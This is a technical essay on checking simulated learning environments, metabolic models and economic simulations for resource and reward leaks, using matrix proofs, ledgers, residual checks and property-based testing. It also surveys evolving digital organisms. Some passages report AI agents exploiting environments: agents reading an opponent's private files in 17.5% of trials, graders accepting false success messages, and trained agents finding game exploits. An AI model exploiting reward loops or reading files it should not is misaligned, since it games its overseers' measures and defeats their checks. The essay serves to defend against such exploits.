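Fritzemeier, Hartleb and colleagues (2017), in *Erroneous energy-generating cycles in published genome scale metabolic networks*, cut off all nutrients in 350 models from three databases. They used a linear program to check whether the reactions could still charge ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, or any of 14 other stores of energy. The reactions could do so in 68% of the models. The rate was 95% in a database of automatically built models, but 3.8% in a carefully curated one.

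One of the simplest loops had three steps. One transporter moved a molecule of malate out of the cell together with two protons. Another brought the malate back in with a sodium ion. A third pumped the sodium out and let one proton in. Each step looks plausible alone, but each round left one extra proton outside. The cell could use that proton's return to make ATP, so the loop created energy from nothing.

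Fritzemeier and colleagues note that the right repair is to correct the number of protons one of the transporters uses, which amounts to adding a missing resource cost. Their repair software could only block reactions, so it blocked the export of malate instead. The software stopped 223 of the 238 faulty models from creating energy from nothing while keeping the cells able to grow. Predicted maximum growth then fell in 206 of those 223 models, typically by more than 25%.

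The calculation is also practical for very large rule sets. Goryanin, Slovianov and colleagues (2026), in *EHMN 2026*, checked a model of human metabolism with 14,321 rows and 22,642 columns, using a solver from a free Python library. They found 37 impossible cycles in it, and none remained after repairs. memote, a test suite for metabolic models, includes similar checks, so modellers can repeat them whenever they change a reaction.

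### Loops of states and rewards

Some rewards depend on where an agent is, not on what it holds. A designer can check these rewards by drawing each state as a point and each possible move as an arrow labelled with its reward $r$. An agent can collect unlimited reward if it can reach a cycle of arrows whose rewards add up to more than zero.

A potential function $\Phi$ rules this out if every move from $s$ to $s'$ satisfies

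$$r(s,s') \le \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Around any cycle the potentials cancel, so the total reward can't be positive.

Conversely, if no cycle has a positive total, such a potential exists. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the highest total reward of any route that ends at $s$, including the route with no moves, which earns 0. Cutting a cycle out of a route never lowers the route's total, so we only need to consider routes that visit each state at most once. There are finitely many of these, so the highest total exists. Adding the move from $s$ to $s'$ to the best route to $s$ gives a route to $s'$, so $\Phi(s')$ is at least $\Phi(s) + r(s,s')$, as required.

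This is a special case of the matrix theorem. Each state has a row, and a move subtracts 1 in the row of the state it leaves and adds 1 in the row of the state it enters. One more row records the reward.

The Bellman–Ford method computes the potential. It normally looks for shortest routes, and as *On the History of the Shortest Path Problem* (2012) explains, it requires only that no cycle has a negative length. Treating each reward as a negative length turns it into a test for reward loops:

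1. Set the potential of every state to 0.
2. Go through all the moves. Whenever $\Phi(s) + r(s,s')$ is higher than $\Phi(s')$, raise $\Phi(s')$ to that value and note which move caused it.
3. Repeat this once for each state. If the last round still raises a potential, there is a cycle with a positive total, and tracing the noted moves backwards leads to it.

In the bicycle example with four places and a goal, a faulty bonus made each move forward worth 2 points and each move back −1. Moving forward and then back earns 1 point, so the potentials never stop rising. If the program subtracts the bonus for each move back, that move is worth −4. The potentials then settle at 0, 2, 4 and 6 for the four places and 106 for the goal, which is the score for riding straight there. This check works for any reward with fixed amounts, whether or not the designer built it from a potential.

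Checking cycles is enough even for agents that try to maximize their long-run average reward. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that when actions have deterministic outcomes, an agent can always achieve the best average reward by repeating a simple cycle, which visits no state twice before returning to its start. But the test ignores discounting, so it can flag a harmless shaping reward like the one that gave an agent 0.1 points per step for standing still.

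Bellman–Ford can also check exchange rates between pairs of goods if the designer uses the logarithm of each rate as the reward. For the log, plank and tool loop, the sum is $\log 4 + \log\tfrac13 + \log 1 = \log\tfrac43$, which is positive.

The number of states is a bigger problem than speed, which is rarely an obstacle. For whole-number rewards, *Deterministic Negative-Weight Shortest Paths in Nearly Linear Time via Path Covers* (Haeupler, Jiang and Saranurak, 2025) gives an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of moves. But ten patches of grass with 11 possible levels each already have about 26 billion combinations, while the resource matrix needs only ten rows for them. Designers should therefore use the matrix for what agents hold, and keep the state version for a small number of places or stages.

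### Sunlight and other declared sources

A world with sunlight or growing grass is designed to create resources, so its full matrix always contains a free loop. The designer can leave the declared sources out of the matrix and test the remaining actions. Software for metabolic models does the same. For example, when *PSAMM* checks for conservation of mass, it excludes by default the reactions that exchange substances with the outside.

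If the remaining actions pass, the designer adds the sources back with a limit on each. Let $x_t$ be the stocks after $t$ steps and $b_i$ the most that the sources can add to resource $i$ per step. Then

$$m^\top x_T \le m^\top x_0 + T\sum_i m_i b_i.$$

In the grazing world, if each unit of grass or sheep energy has a weight of 1, the weighted total is at most $15{,}000 + 100T$, which limits the size of the herd.

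The designer has to name the sources by hand. Müller and colleagues define an import as any reaction that reduces no substance, even if it requires one to be present. Under that definition, eating grass without removing any would count as an import. Software that sorted the columns automatically could therefore set the faulty rule aside as a source and approve the rest of the world.

The limit must also hold for any number of agents. If agents can cheaply create more agents, a daily allowance of 5 coins per agent is not a bounded source, because the total inflow grows with the population. In that case, the matrix should include the allowance as an action that an agent carries out.

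### Where the proof fails

The linear program can find loops that no agent could carry out. Suppose a spell turns one coin into two but works only near a dragon egg, and the world has no eggs and no way to make one. The spell doesn't use up the egg, so its column contains only a gain of one coin, and the program finds a free loop.

Memmi describes a test that removes some of these false alarms. It takes a weighted total that no action can change and compares its starting value with the amount an action needs. The number of eggs is always 0 and the spell needs 1, so the designer can delete that column. Other methods work out exactly what a Petri net can do from a given start. *Petri Nets* (2015), a set of lecture notes, treats these separately from linear programming, which can settle only some cases.

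Chance can also cause false alarms. If a lottery ticket costs 1 coin and pays 10 with a probability of 5%, a column for winning shows a gain of 9 coins, and the program will find a solution that wins every time. Using a single column with the average change, a loss of half a coin, avoids this. But the proof then covers only average wealth, and an agent can still gain many coins by luck.

Gains that depend on the state cause a more serious problem, because each column of the linear program can hold only one fixed change. In Yaeger's repair of Polyworld, for instance, parents give up a fraction of their energy, so the amount differs from birth to birth. The designer can still assign values to resources and prove by algebra that no birth increases the total value. If each unit of energy is worth 1, whether a parent or a child holds it, a transfer of any size leaves the total unchanged. But the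 designer can no longer use the linear program to search for loops without adding a separate column for each case.

Combining conditions that never occur together can also create false loops. Fritzemeier and colleagues point out that one part of a cycle may be possible only in one environment and the rest only in another. Testing each environment separately avoids this problem but can miss real loops. If grain costs 1 coin in summer and sells for 2 in winter, neither season contains a loop, but an agent that can store grain for free doubles its money every year.

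The columns also have to match what the environment's code computes, including rounding. For the shop that rounded apple payments to the nearest coin, the correct columns are "buy ten apples for 6 coins" and "sell one apple for 1 coin", and the linear program finds the loop. Columns based on the unrounded price would cancel out, and the linear program would miss it.

Errors in simulated physics are harder to include in the proof because they change at every step. If the designer can show that the error adds at most a fixed amount of energy per step, they can treat it as an energy source with that limit. This doesn't work for the explicit Euler method, because its error grows with the system's energy.

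The proof doesn't cover rules that are missing from the matrix. The colony passes the test if births use 90 units, because eating a child returns only 80. But suppose children can also grow up and add all of their 100 units to the colony's energy. This adds a column with $+100$ energy and $-1$ child, and the colony gains 10 units for every child it raises. Births would have to use at least 100 units to prevent this.

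Such gaps are easy to leave when the designer writes the matrix from memory instead of from the code. For StoreBench, a matrix with a single column for publishing a product would have included the listing fee and passed, although the program had a second publishing tool that charged nothing. A rule set that passed can also fail when a designer adds rules. *Unveiling Metabolic Engineering Strategies by Quantitative Heterologous Pathway Design* started from a model that merged the reactions of 108 models across 35 species. The merged model predicted 100 molecules of acetate from each molecule of glucose, when the maximum possible is 3. It also lacked information on the direction of reactions, so combining the rules may not have been the only cause.

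## Checking the accounts of a running environment

The matrix proof covers the rules as the designer wrote them, but the program may not follow them. To check, the designer has to compare the stocks with the ledger while the environment runs. Economists have long used this kind of bookkeeping in stock-flow consistent models, which Hazan (2017), in *Stock-flow consistent macroeconomic model with nonuniform distributional constraint*, dates to the 1950s.

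### Balance sheets and transaction matrices

In a stock-flow consistent model, every payment has a payer and a receiver, and every financial asset is someone's liability. The two tables below express these rules, using the layout from *Volume of the steady-state space of financial flows* (Hazan, 2016) for an economy of households, firms and banks. The numbers are invented. The balance sheet shows the stocks at one moment.

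| | Households | Firms | Bank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | +80 | +20 | −100 | 0 |
| Loans | 0 | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Machines | 0 | +100 | 0 | +100 |
| Net worth | −80 | −20 | 0 | −100 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A deposit is money the bank owes its customer, so it has a plus sign in the customer's column and a minus sign in the bank's. The rows for deposits and loans therefore sum to zero. The row for machines doesn't, because a machine isn't anyone's debt. Net worth has a minus sign so that each column sums to zero.

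The transaction matrix shows the payments during one period.

| | Households | Firms | Bank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | +50 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Consumption | −45 | +45 | 0 | 0 |
| Interest on loans | 0 | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Interest on deposits | +4 | +1 | −5 | 0 |
| New loan | 0 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Change in deposits | −9 | −1 | +10 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The households put their remaining 9 units in the bank. This deposit is a use of their money, so it has a minus sign. Total deposits rise from 100 to 110 because the bank has made a new loan of 10. A check that the amount of money stays constant would raise a false alarm, but the rows still sum to zero because the new money comes with an equal debt.

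Hazan's 2017 paper credits the principle behind these tables, quadruple-entry bookkeeping, to the economist Morris Copeland. Each payment requires four entries, two for each party. When firms pay 50 in wages, the households record 50 of income and 50 more in their accounts, while the firms record 50 of costs and 50 less in theirs. If a program fails to subtract the 50 from the firms' accounts, the firms' column and the deposits row are both off by 50, and the missing entry is in the cell where they cross.

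This check works only if the program reads the change in deposits from the accounts. If it calculates the change as whatever makes the column balance, the column will balance even when there is an error. Likewise, the columns of the balance sheet always balance because net worth is defined as assets minus liabilities.

### Checks that economists and testers have used

*Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (Terry-Doyle and Barrett, 2025) simulates an economy of households, two kinds of firms and banks to test whether it would be stable without growth. The model's transaction matrix has 13 kinds of flow, one of which covers bankruptcies. A program that simply deleted a bankrupt firm would create money, but the matrix records the unpaid debt as a gain for the firm and an equal loss for the banks.

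These matrices contain symbols instead of numbers. They show that the model's equations are consistent, but an error in the code could still make the accounts of a particular run inconsistent. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also takes its accounting from the Godley and Lavoie textbook that Terry-Doyle and Barrett follow, so the practice is current.

In *COVID-Town*, Mellacher (2020) checked his model of a German town in the pandemic while it ran. The model has no way to create money, so he required the combined funds of people, firms and the government to stay constant throughout the simulation. He also expected each agent's funds to change little when there was no virus, apart from effects he could trace to the timing of wages and to unstable demand for leisure. This second check could reveal a payment to the wrong agent, which wouldn't change the total. Mellacher doesn't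 mention any fault that either check caught.

Tests of the simulated workplaces in which developers evaluate AI agents have caught better-documented faults. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) examined 34 tools that agents can use to change these workplaces. They used each tool's description to write a contract listing what must be true before an agent uses the tool and what the tool must change. Seven of the tools broke their contracts.

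In a simulated airline, the program didn't release the seats when an agent cancelled a booking. A ledger of seats would catch this fault, because the seats leave the booking without returning to the stock of free ones. In a simulated phone company, an agent could add 40 gigabytes of data to a suspended line, although the description required an active one. A ledger of money would have missed this fault, because the customer was still billed 80 dollars. The contract caught it because it also covered who may buy.

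### A procedure for a learning environment

A designer can apply the same bookkeeping to any environment with resources:

1. List every stock, source and sink. Include stocks that are easy to forget, such as the energy in dead bodies, goods in transit and refunds that the shop hasn't paid yet. Set a limit on what each source can add per step.
2. Let the code change stocks only through one transfer function. It takes the resource, the amount, the giver, the receiver and the reason, and writes them in the ledger. It rejects negative amounts and payments that the giver can't afford, and completes both halves of a transfer or neither.
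3. After every step, count the stocks directly and calculate the residual, which is the part of the change that the ledger doesn't explain:

$$\text{residual} = \text{change in total stock} - (\text{declared sources} - \text{declared sinks}).$$

4. Compare the residual with a tolerance based on the numerical error of the simulation.
5. If the residual is too large, stop the run or flag it, and save what is needed to repeat it.

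The direct count in step 3 matters because a function can report a change that never happened. In MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital that Bellibatlu and colleagues examined, agents receive a message that their update to a patient's record succeeded, but the record does not change. The grader then counts the message as evidence of the update.

The next table shows two adults in a world like early Polyworld. Each step adds 10 units of food, and the adults use 6 units of energy between them. They eat 20 units of food in steps 1 and 3. In step 2 they have a child, which receives 40 units of energy that the simulation doesn't deduct from its parents. In step 3 the child uses 2 units.

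| Step | Food | Adults | Child | Total | Change in total | Sources minus sinks | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 200 | 0 | 250 | | | |
| 1 | 40 | 214 | 0 | 254 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 208 | 40 | 298 | +44 | +4 | **+40** |
| 3 | 40 | 222 | 38 | 300 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

The residual is 40 in the step with the birth and zero in the others. If the birth had gone through the transfer function, the programmer would have had to name a source for the 40 units. A careless programmer might name sunlight, and the residual would then be zero. A limit on each source, such as 10 units per step for sunlight, would catch this error.

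Faults can also cancel out. If a body containing 40 units vanished in the same step as the birth, the total would look right. The designer should therefore calculate a residual for each stock as well as for the total by comparing each agent's change in energy with that agent's ledger entries.

### Setting the tolerance

Computers round most fractions, so even a correct environment can have a small residual. If $n$ positive numbers add up to $X$, rounding can put the computed sum off by up to about $nuX$, where $u$ is the largest relative rounding error (about $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ in double precision and $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in single precision). For 1,000 patches with 10,000 units of grass in total, the limit is about a billionth of a unit in double precision but 0.6 units in single precision, which is enough to hide a real leak. Money stored as an integer number of cents needs no tolerance,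 because adding integers involves no rounding.

A leak can also stay below the tolerance at every step. With a tolerance of 0.01 units, a leak of 0.005 units per step would never set off the alarm, but it would create 50 units in 10,000 steps. The designer should therefore also check the running total of the residuals. Random rounding errors partly cancel, so their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the total from a steady leak grows in proportion to the number of steps.

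Simulated physics needs a wider tolerance. *PhysCodeBench* allows momentum to change by 5% in a collision and requires elastic collisions to keep at least 95% of their kinetic energy. To catch collisions that create energy, a designer also needs an upper limit, because a collision that doubled the kinetic energy would still meet the 95% requirement. Even a 5% gain per collision would multiply the energy by about 130 after 100 collisions. For soft bodies and fluids, which normally lose some energy, *PhysCodeBench* instead requires that energy never rises.

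Repeating the run with a shorter time step can help identify the cause of a residual. A residual caused by the time step should shrink, as it did in Acrobot, while one caused by a missing rule stays about the same.

### Stopping a run or flagging it

During development, stopping at the first unexplained change is best because the cause is still easy to find. In training, stopping can create an exploit. If an agent keeps its reward when the check ends an episode, it may learn to trigger the check just before a large resource deduction. Leaving the whole episode out of training avoids this.

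Flagging violations works better for long simulations that should keep running. *Towards A Novel Unified Framework* (2017) proposes placing observer agents inside a simulation to check invariants and log every violation.

A full count at every step may be too slow in a large world. The designer can instead count every 1,024 steps and, if the running total is off, replay the run to find where the leak began. Testing the midpoint halves the range each time, so ten tests are enough to find a leak whose effect doesn't later cancel out. This requires runs that repeat exactly. Raghuvanshi and colleagues report that replaying the same actions in StoreBench reproduces its ledger byte for byte.

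### Testing random sequences of actions

A residual appears only if some agent takes the action that causes it. Property-based testing tries to trigger such actions before training. The tester states an invariant, and the software looks for a violation by running the code on many random inputs. For an environment, an input is a starting state and a sequence of actions, and the invariant is that the residual stays within the tolerance. When an input violates the invariant, the software tries to simplify it. For the birth that takes no resources from the parents, the simplified input should contain two adults and a single mating.

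Researchers usually evaluate such tests by making small deliberate changes to the code, called seeded faults, and checking whether the tests fail. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, did this in 40 projects. The average property-based test found about 50 times as many seeded faults as the average unit test, which checks a particular example. Of the faults the property-based tests found, 76% came up within the first 20 inputs.

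Twenty inputs may be far too few to test a rare event. If 1% of random sequences include a birth, 20 sequences have only an 18% chance of including one, and the tester needs about 300 for a 95% chance. Starting some tests with two adults that are ready to mate takes fewer runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues also found that tests can fail to reach a fault. They seeded faults to test their own checker, and in 29 of the 33 misses they analysed, the contract covered the fault but none of the test calls triggered it.

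The expected result also has to come from outside the code being tested. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) studied an air traffic control simulator with 12 sets of property-based tests. The tests ran 9,870 simulated sequences in about 1.4 seconds, but of 366 seeded faults, they caught only 3 that the hand-written tests had missed.

One of the tests checked the width of the loop that a waiting aircraft flies. A seeded fault reduced the aircraft's speed and made the loop 24% too narrow. The test allowed a 6% error but still passed, because it calculated the expected width from the same wrong speed. When Canedo took the speed from published flight procedures instead, the tests caught 8 more of the 46 faults in that part of the code. Adding a missing test also exposed two real defects that nobody had noticed in use.

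*PROGRESS* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a program called EvoSuite generated tests from code that already contained seeded faults, and the tests caught none of the 562 faults. Similarly, an environment's check can't find free births if it calculates how much energy a newborn should have by calling the function that creates newborns.

*SABCEMM* (2018) describes a market simulator whose developers check the program by calculating one time step of each model by hand. They usually replace the random numbers with constants so that the two results should match exactly.

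AI agents can now write many of these tests. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tested 100 Python packages and produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 reports, chosen at random from the top-scoring 80% on a first grading, and judged 56% of them valid. They estimated the cost at $9.93 per valid bug. Only 32% of the sample were both valid and worth reporting to the developers, which would raise the cost to about $17 per bug worth reporting. One confirmed bug made a random number generator in NumPy, a widely used library, return negative values when it should have returned only zero or more. In a simulated shop that drew its order sizes from this generator, a negative value could turn a charge into a payment.

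### Comparing pairs of runs

Metamorphic testing checks whether the results of two runs are related as they should be, which is possible even when nobody knows the right result of either run. For example, buying ten apples together should cost the same as buying them one at a time. A shop that rounds each payment to the nearest coin can fail this test even though its ledger balances, since every coin the agent gains comes from the shop.

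A designer can also double every amount of energy in a world, including starting stocks, growth, costs and thresholds. The same actions should then leave every stock twice as large. The test fails if the program still gives each newborn 40 units.

*Systematic Testing of Genetic Algorithms* (2018) applied the method to a program that evolves solutions to mathematical problems. One test found a real fault in which the program favoured high scores when low ones were better. Together, the tests caught 147 of 182 seeded faults. Most of the others were in code that no test ran.

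Checking takes modest effort when the simulation runs quickly. In *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026), AI agents took about 44 seconds to produce each accepted relation, and each test took about 17 seconds to run.

Testers can also aim for pairs of runs that use different parts of the code, since a fault that affects both runs equally may not show up. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) measures how much the code used by the two runs differs. In a case study on database software, using this measure to guide the choice of tests exposed 41% more bugs than using ordinary code coverage, which only counts the code that runs.

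### Training agents to find leaks

Random play rarely exposes faults that take skill to reach. In *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022), an agent that played at random seldom found the planted bugs, partly because it lost quickly. An agent rewarded for both playing and finding bugs found them more often. Trained agents can also find faults while pursuing an ordinary goal. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to walk through a wall that lacked the data needed to make it solid.

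A trained agent tends to settle on one exploit, however. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Twenty separate training runs produced only two strategies. The researchers then trained agents one after another and stopped rewarding shots similar to those earlier agents had found. Six of the resulting strategies matched exploits human testers had discovered. Ten rounds took 14 hours on one computer, and 30 rounds took 48 hours.

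The same approach could work with the residual as the reward. The agent's reward would be the amount of energy or money unaccounted for in the ledger, and once the agent found a leak, the designer would fix the leak or stop rewarding it. This should be easiest in simulated physics, where small errors give the agent something to increase from the start. In a shop whose books are exact, the reward would stay at zero until the agent found a leak by chance. There seem to be no published experiments with this reward, so its usefulness is still a guess.

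### Faults that leave the books balanced

A residual of zero means only that nothing appeared or vanished without a declared cause. Many exploits don't involve either.

| Fault | What the ledger shows | Another check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent steals 10 coins | −10 for the victim, +10 for the thief | Require the payer's consent |
| Two agents sell a sword back and forth to collect a trading bonus | Matching payments and a declared bonus | Limit the bonus for each pair of agents |
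| An action skips its fee | No payment | List the entries that each action must make |
| The score measures the wrong thing | Correct stocks | Measure success separately |
| An agent reads the answer | No change in any stock | Log who reads what |

StoreBench let agents republish a product without paying the listing fee. This missing cost created no money, so the total would still have been correct. To find such gaps, the designer needs a contract for each action, specifying what it should cost, as well as the residual.

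Reward has no fixed supply to balance, but the designer can still record the cause of each reward and limit the total from each cause to the most that intended play could earn. For the racing boat, a natural limit would be one hit per target, and the ledger would flag the first repeat hit.

Leaked information can matter as much as leaked money. In the games that Roth and colleagues built with planted exploits, some files contained the opponent's private instructions. Across 12 models, the agents read these files in 17.5% of trials on average. Reading a file doesn't change any balance of coins or energy, so checking those balances would not detect it.

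### When to run the checks

Faults are easiest to deal with before training, because they haven't yet influenced an agent. The matrix proof, random action sequences and paired runs all belong at this stage. So does a test of the checker itself, in which the designer deletes one resource deduction from the code and confirms that the checker raises an alarm.

The residual check should stay on during training because agents get better at reaching unusual states. Zarov and colleagues audited the environments for Avalon-M1 before training, but wrote that the real test came when increasingly capable agents tried to maximise the reward. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which presents a language model for command-line work, describes checks at three points. The team removes leaked solutions before collecting sessions, blocks suspicious commands while the agent works, and audits the sessions afterwards. It leaves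 confirmed exploits out of training and uses them to write new blocking rules.

Every change to the rules calls for rerunning the full set of tests, including one for each past exploit, as in StoreBench, because new code may, for instance, change a stock without using the transfer function. But repeating a weak test adds little. One of Canedo's sets of tests passed after each of the 29 changes programmers made to the simulator's core in a month. It checked that a waiting aircraft flew the parts of its loop in the right order, but not where the loop was. The tests had also passed when an aircraft in live use flew a perfectly shaped loop 8.5 nautical miles from the point it was supposed to circle.

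## What enforced resource budgets do to evolving populations

Agents can still exploit one another when an environment limits the resources they use. In Tierra, Tom Ray's 1990 world of self-copying programs, every organism needed processor time to act and memory to live in. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray treats processor time as the organisms' energy and memory as their matter. All the organisms descended from one 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Parasites evolved, then organisms immune to the parasites, then parasites that got around the immunity. Hyper-parasites made the parasites reproduce them and drove the parasites to extinction.

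A budget limits only the resources it covers. *Ecological Evolution* (Ray, 1996) names two resources that Tierra's organisms took from each other: processor time and the information in their code. A parasite that ran a neighbour's copying code could leave that code out of its own body, so it needed less time and memory to reproduce. Reading the code didn't use it up, so a budget for time and memory didn't cover the information the parasite took.

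Hickinbotham and Stepney (2015), in *Environmental bias forces parasitism in Tierra*, found four sources of bias in how Tierra's organisms evolve. Parasites still appeared after they removed three of these biases. According to *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, both Tierra and Avida, a similar world, produced a rich variety of organisms at first, but new kinds gradually stopped appearing, so limiting the time and memory organisms could use wasn't enough to keep evolution open-ended.

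### Flow-Lenia, where matter can only move

Lenia is a grid of cells, each with a value between 0 and 1. At each step, the program takes a weighted average of the values around each cell, converts it into a growth rate between −1 and 1, and adds a small part of that rate to the cell's value. If a cell at 0.5 has a growth rate of 1 and the program adds a fifth of it, the cell rises to 0.7 without taking the 0.2 from any other cell. Some settings produce compact moving patterns that look like microscopic creatures, but most produce patterns that vanish or spread across the whole grid.

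Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Lenia*, changed the update so that it moves matter instead of creating it:

1. The program calculates the same number as before from each cell's surroundings, but treats it as an affinity $U$, which measures how strongly the cell attracts matter.
2. It turns the affinity and the amount of matter $A$ into a flow. With $\nabla$ for the slope of a quantity across the grid and $\beta$ for a crowding limit,

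$$F = (1-\alpha)\nabla U - \alpha\nabla A, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(1, (A/\beta)^n\right).$$

3. It moves each cell's matter along the flow and spreads it over a small square around the destination.
4. Each cell adds up the matter that arrives.

With $n = 2$, a cell at half the crowding limit has $\alpha = 0.25$, so its matter mostly moves towards higher affinity. At the limit, the matter only spreads out.

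The third step conserves matter because it divides each cell's contents into shares that add up to 100%, whatever the flow. Suppose the flow moves a cell's contents a quarter of a cell to the right, and the square is 1.3 cells wide, as in the experiments. The square then covers 0.9 of the old cell's width and 0.4 of its neighbour's. The old cell keeps 0.9/1.3, or 69%, of the contents, and the neighbour gets the other 31%.

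Flow-Lenia conserves matter, so a pattern can't vanish or grow until it fills the grid, and affinity usually holds it together. Plantec and colleagues ran Lenia and Flow-Lenia with the same 105 randomly chosen parameter sets. Most Flow-Lenia patterns stayed localised, while most Lenia patterns disappeared or exploded. Conservation doesn't guarantee localised patterns, since matter can also spread thinly, as it did under a few hand-picked settings.

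Lenia and Flow-Lenia also differed when patterns were evolved to move quickly in one direction. In Lenia, the search produced only exploding patterns. Their growth may have counted as movement, but they still did worse than the creatures that evolved in Flow-Lenia.

### Adding dissipation and food

Matter in Flow-Lenia can also carry part of its own update rule, which works like a genome. When matter with different genomes arrives in one cell, the program picks one of the genomes at random, with better odds for those carried by more matter, and all the matter in the cell adopts it. A species can therefore grow only by converting other species' matter to its own genome.

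Plantec and colleagues compared three versions of this world over 500,000 steps, with five runs of each. The basic version kept the total amount of matter constant. A dissipative version regularly removed patches of matter and added random new creatures in one corner. In a third version, creatures steadily lost mass and had to replace it by eating food or converting other creatures.

The researchers expected dissipation and food to stimulate evolution. They measured evolutionary activity by adding up how much matter each species had held over time, and again by counting only increases in a species' share. On both measures, the dissipative world scored highest and the basic one lowest. But both measures rise with the total amount of matter, which was no longer constant. When the researchers divided by that total, the basic world scored highest on average, although the food world caught up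 by the end. The dissipative world scored far lower than either.

The dissipative world also had the least genetic diversity, even though it was the only one that received random newcomers. Diversity rose steadily in the basic world. It rose faster at first in the food world, then levelled off.

These results don't show that an accounting leak would harm evolution. A ledger could record the added creatures, the decay and the food as declared sources and sinks, so all three worlds could have balanced accounts. The experiment compares a closed world with two open ones, and also varies other conditions, such as how often residents are destroyed at random.

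### Programs that pay for every instruction

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, studied whether programs evolve to steal energy when everything they do uses it. Their world contains 16,384 programs, each of which starts as 32 random bytes of machine code. They interact in rounds called epochs:

1. Each program receives 24 units of energy and can hold at most 255.
2. The simulator pairs the programs and joins each pair into a 64-byte loop, which both programs can read and overwrite.
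3. The programs take turns at random. If they have $E_i$ and $E_j$ units, program $i$ acts next with probability $E_i/(E_i+E_j)$. Every instruction uses one unit, even an invalid one.
4. The simulator cuts the loop in half, and the resulting programs keep the leftover energy.

The world has no command for reproduction, so programs must evolve code that copies them over their partners. An efficient replicator written by hand takes 11 bytes. If copying uses 11 units, a program saves 13 of the 24 it receives.

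A program can also steal energy from its partner. If it takes 16 units, the partner loses all 16, but the program gains only 12.8 and the other fifth is lost. The table shows how a program's energy changes over an epoch in which it also makes a copy.

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals 16 | +25.8 | +9.8 |

Stealing creates a prisoner's dilemma because it gives a program more energy whatever its partner does, but two programs that both steal gain less than two that don't.

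Even so, stealing fell to a low level with every steal size the researchers tried, and also when programs could choose how much to take. It fell even though the simulator paired programs at random and the programs couldn't remember earlier partners. Not stealing is a limited kind of cooperation, because the programs still reproduce by overwriting their partners.

Part of the explanation is that thieves can run out of energy before they finish copying themselves. Two programs without savings have 48 units between them. If a thief steals $\delta$ units with each of its 11 writes, it uses up $1 + 0.2\delta$ units of the pair's energy per write. It fails to finish if

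$$48 < 11(1 + 0.2\delta),$$

which means $\delta$ above about 16.8. This fits a test without mutations, in which thieves did significantly worse when they took 32 units at a time than when they took 16.

### What the controls rule out

Wasteful theft does not seem to be the whole explanation, because thieves should then be more common when theft wastes less. Jha and colleagues varied the share of stolen energy that thieves keep from 25% to 95%, and the proportion of thieves stayed between 17% and 21%, with no clear trend. The proportion varied more with the amount thieves took, from 31% at 16 units to 7.5% at 24 and 30% at 64, but this pattern does not fit the threshold.

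A simpler model suggests that the timing of reproduction also matters. In this model, each agent either always steals or never does, and mutual theft always destroys energy. Thieves take over if reproduction depends on energy after the interaction, because they can immediately use what they stole, but agents that don't steal take over if reproduction is decided before the interaction. The energy lost to mutual theft therefore isn't enough by itself to suppress theft. In the main experiment, programs could evolve when they reproduced.

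In another control, Jha and colleagues tested whether stealing was rare only because it made no difference to selection. They added an instruction for giving energy away and stopped the supply to any program with more than 128 units. A program above that limit could then give energy to its partner, receive the supply and get the energy back. When the program with more energy always ran first, programs stole or shared more and had more energy than when the order was random. In one of these settings, stealing spread through much of the population and the code became less complex, so an energy budget doesn't always suppress stealing.

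The lending trick also shows that tracing every unit to a declared source doesn't prevent agents from making that source release units more often. The researchers allowed this deliberately, but a designer who allowed it by accident would need a limit on the source to notice it.

It also matters whose energy an action uses. With stealing turned off, the researchers compared taking energy from the program that runs an instruction with taking it from the program whose memory holds the instruction. Under the second rule, some programs evolved to run their copying instructions from the partner's half of the loop, so the copying used the partner's energy. The pair used the same amount of energy per instruction under both rules, so a check of the total would not have caught this.

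### Unequal energy and earned energy

Jha and colleagues then made the supply, which had been the same for every program, depend on a program's position on a grid. Populations collapsed into simpler programs with little energy when the simulator still paired programs from anywhere at random, but they kept much more energy and evolved more complex code when it paired only neighbours. Efficient replicators emerged in the rich areas and later spread into the poorer ones.

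Programs also did less useful work when they could get more energy for free. In a further experiment, they could earn energy by adding numbers, and received a free supply only if their reserves were below a threshold. The higher the threshold, the fewer sums they solved. When energy was scarce, they favored sums that required reading a partner's number and rewarded both programs, even though working alone was safer.

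These experiments show how the supply of energy and the rules for using it affect evolution. They don't show what conservation adds, because programs used energy to run instructions in all of them. Self-replication can emerge without an energy budget. Jha and colleagues note that it had already emerged from random code in the earlier work to which they added the energy requirement.

### A charge for genome length

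Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, removed the fitness score completely and relied on limits instead. The main part of a genome's cost is

$$0.005 \times \text{length}^{1.5},$$

so a genome of length 100 costs 5 units and one of length 400 costs 40. As Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, explains, the program rejects any offspring whose cost exceeds a threshold, so the charge works more like a cap. The limits aren't fixed either. A controller adjusts them to keep 70 to 90% of the population viable, and a second mechanism brings back old genomes when novelty falls too low.

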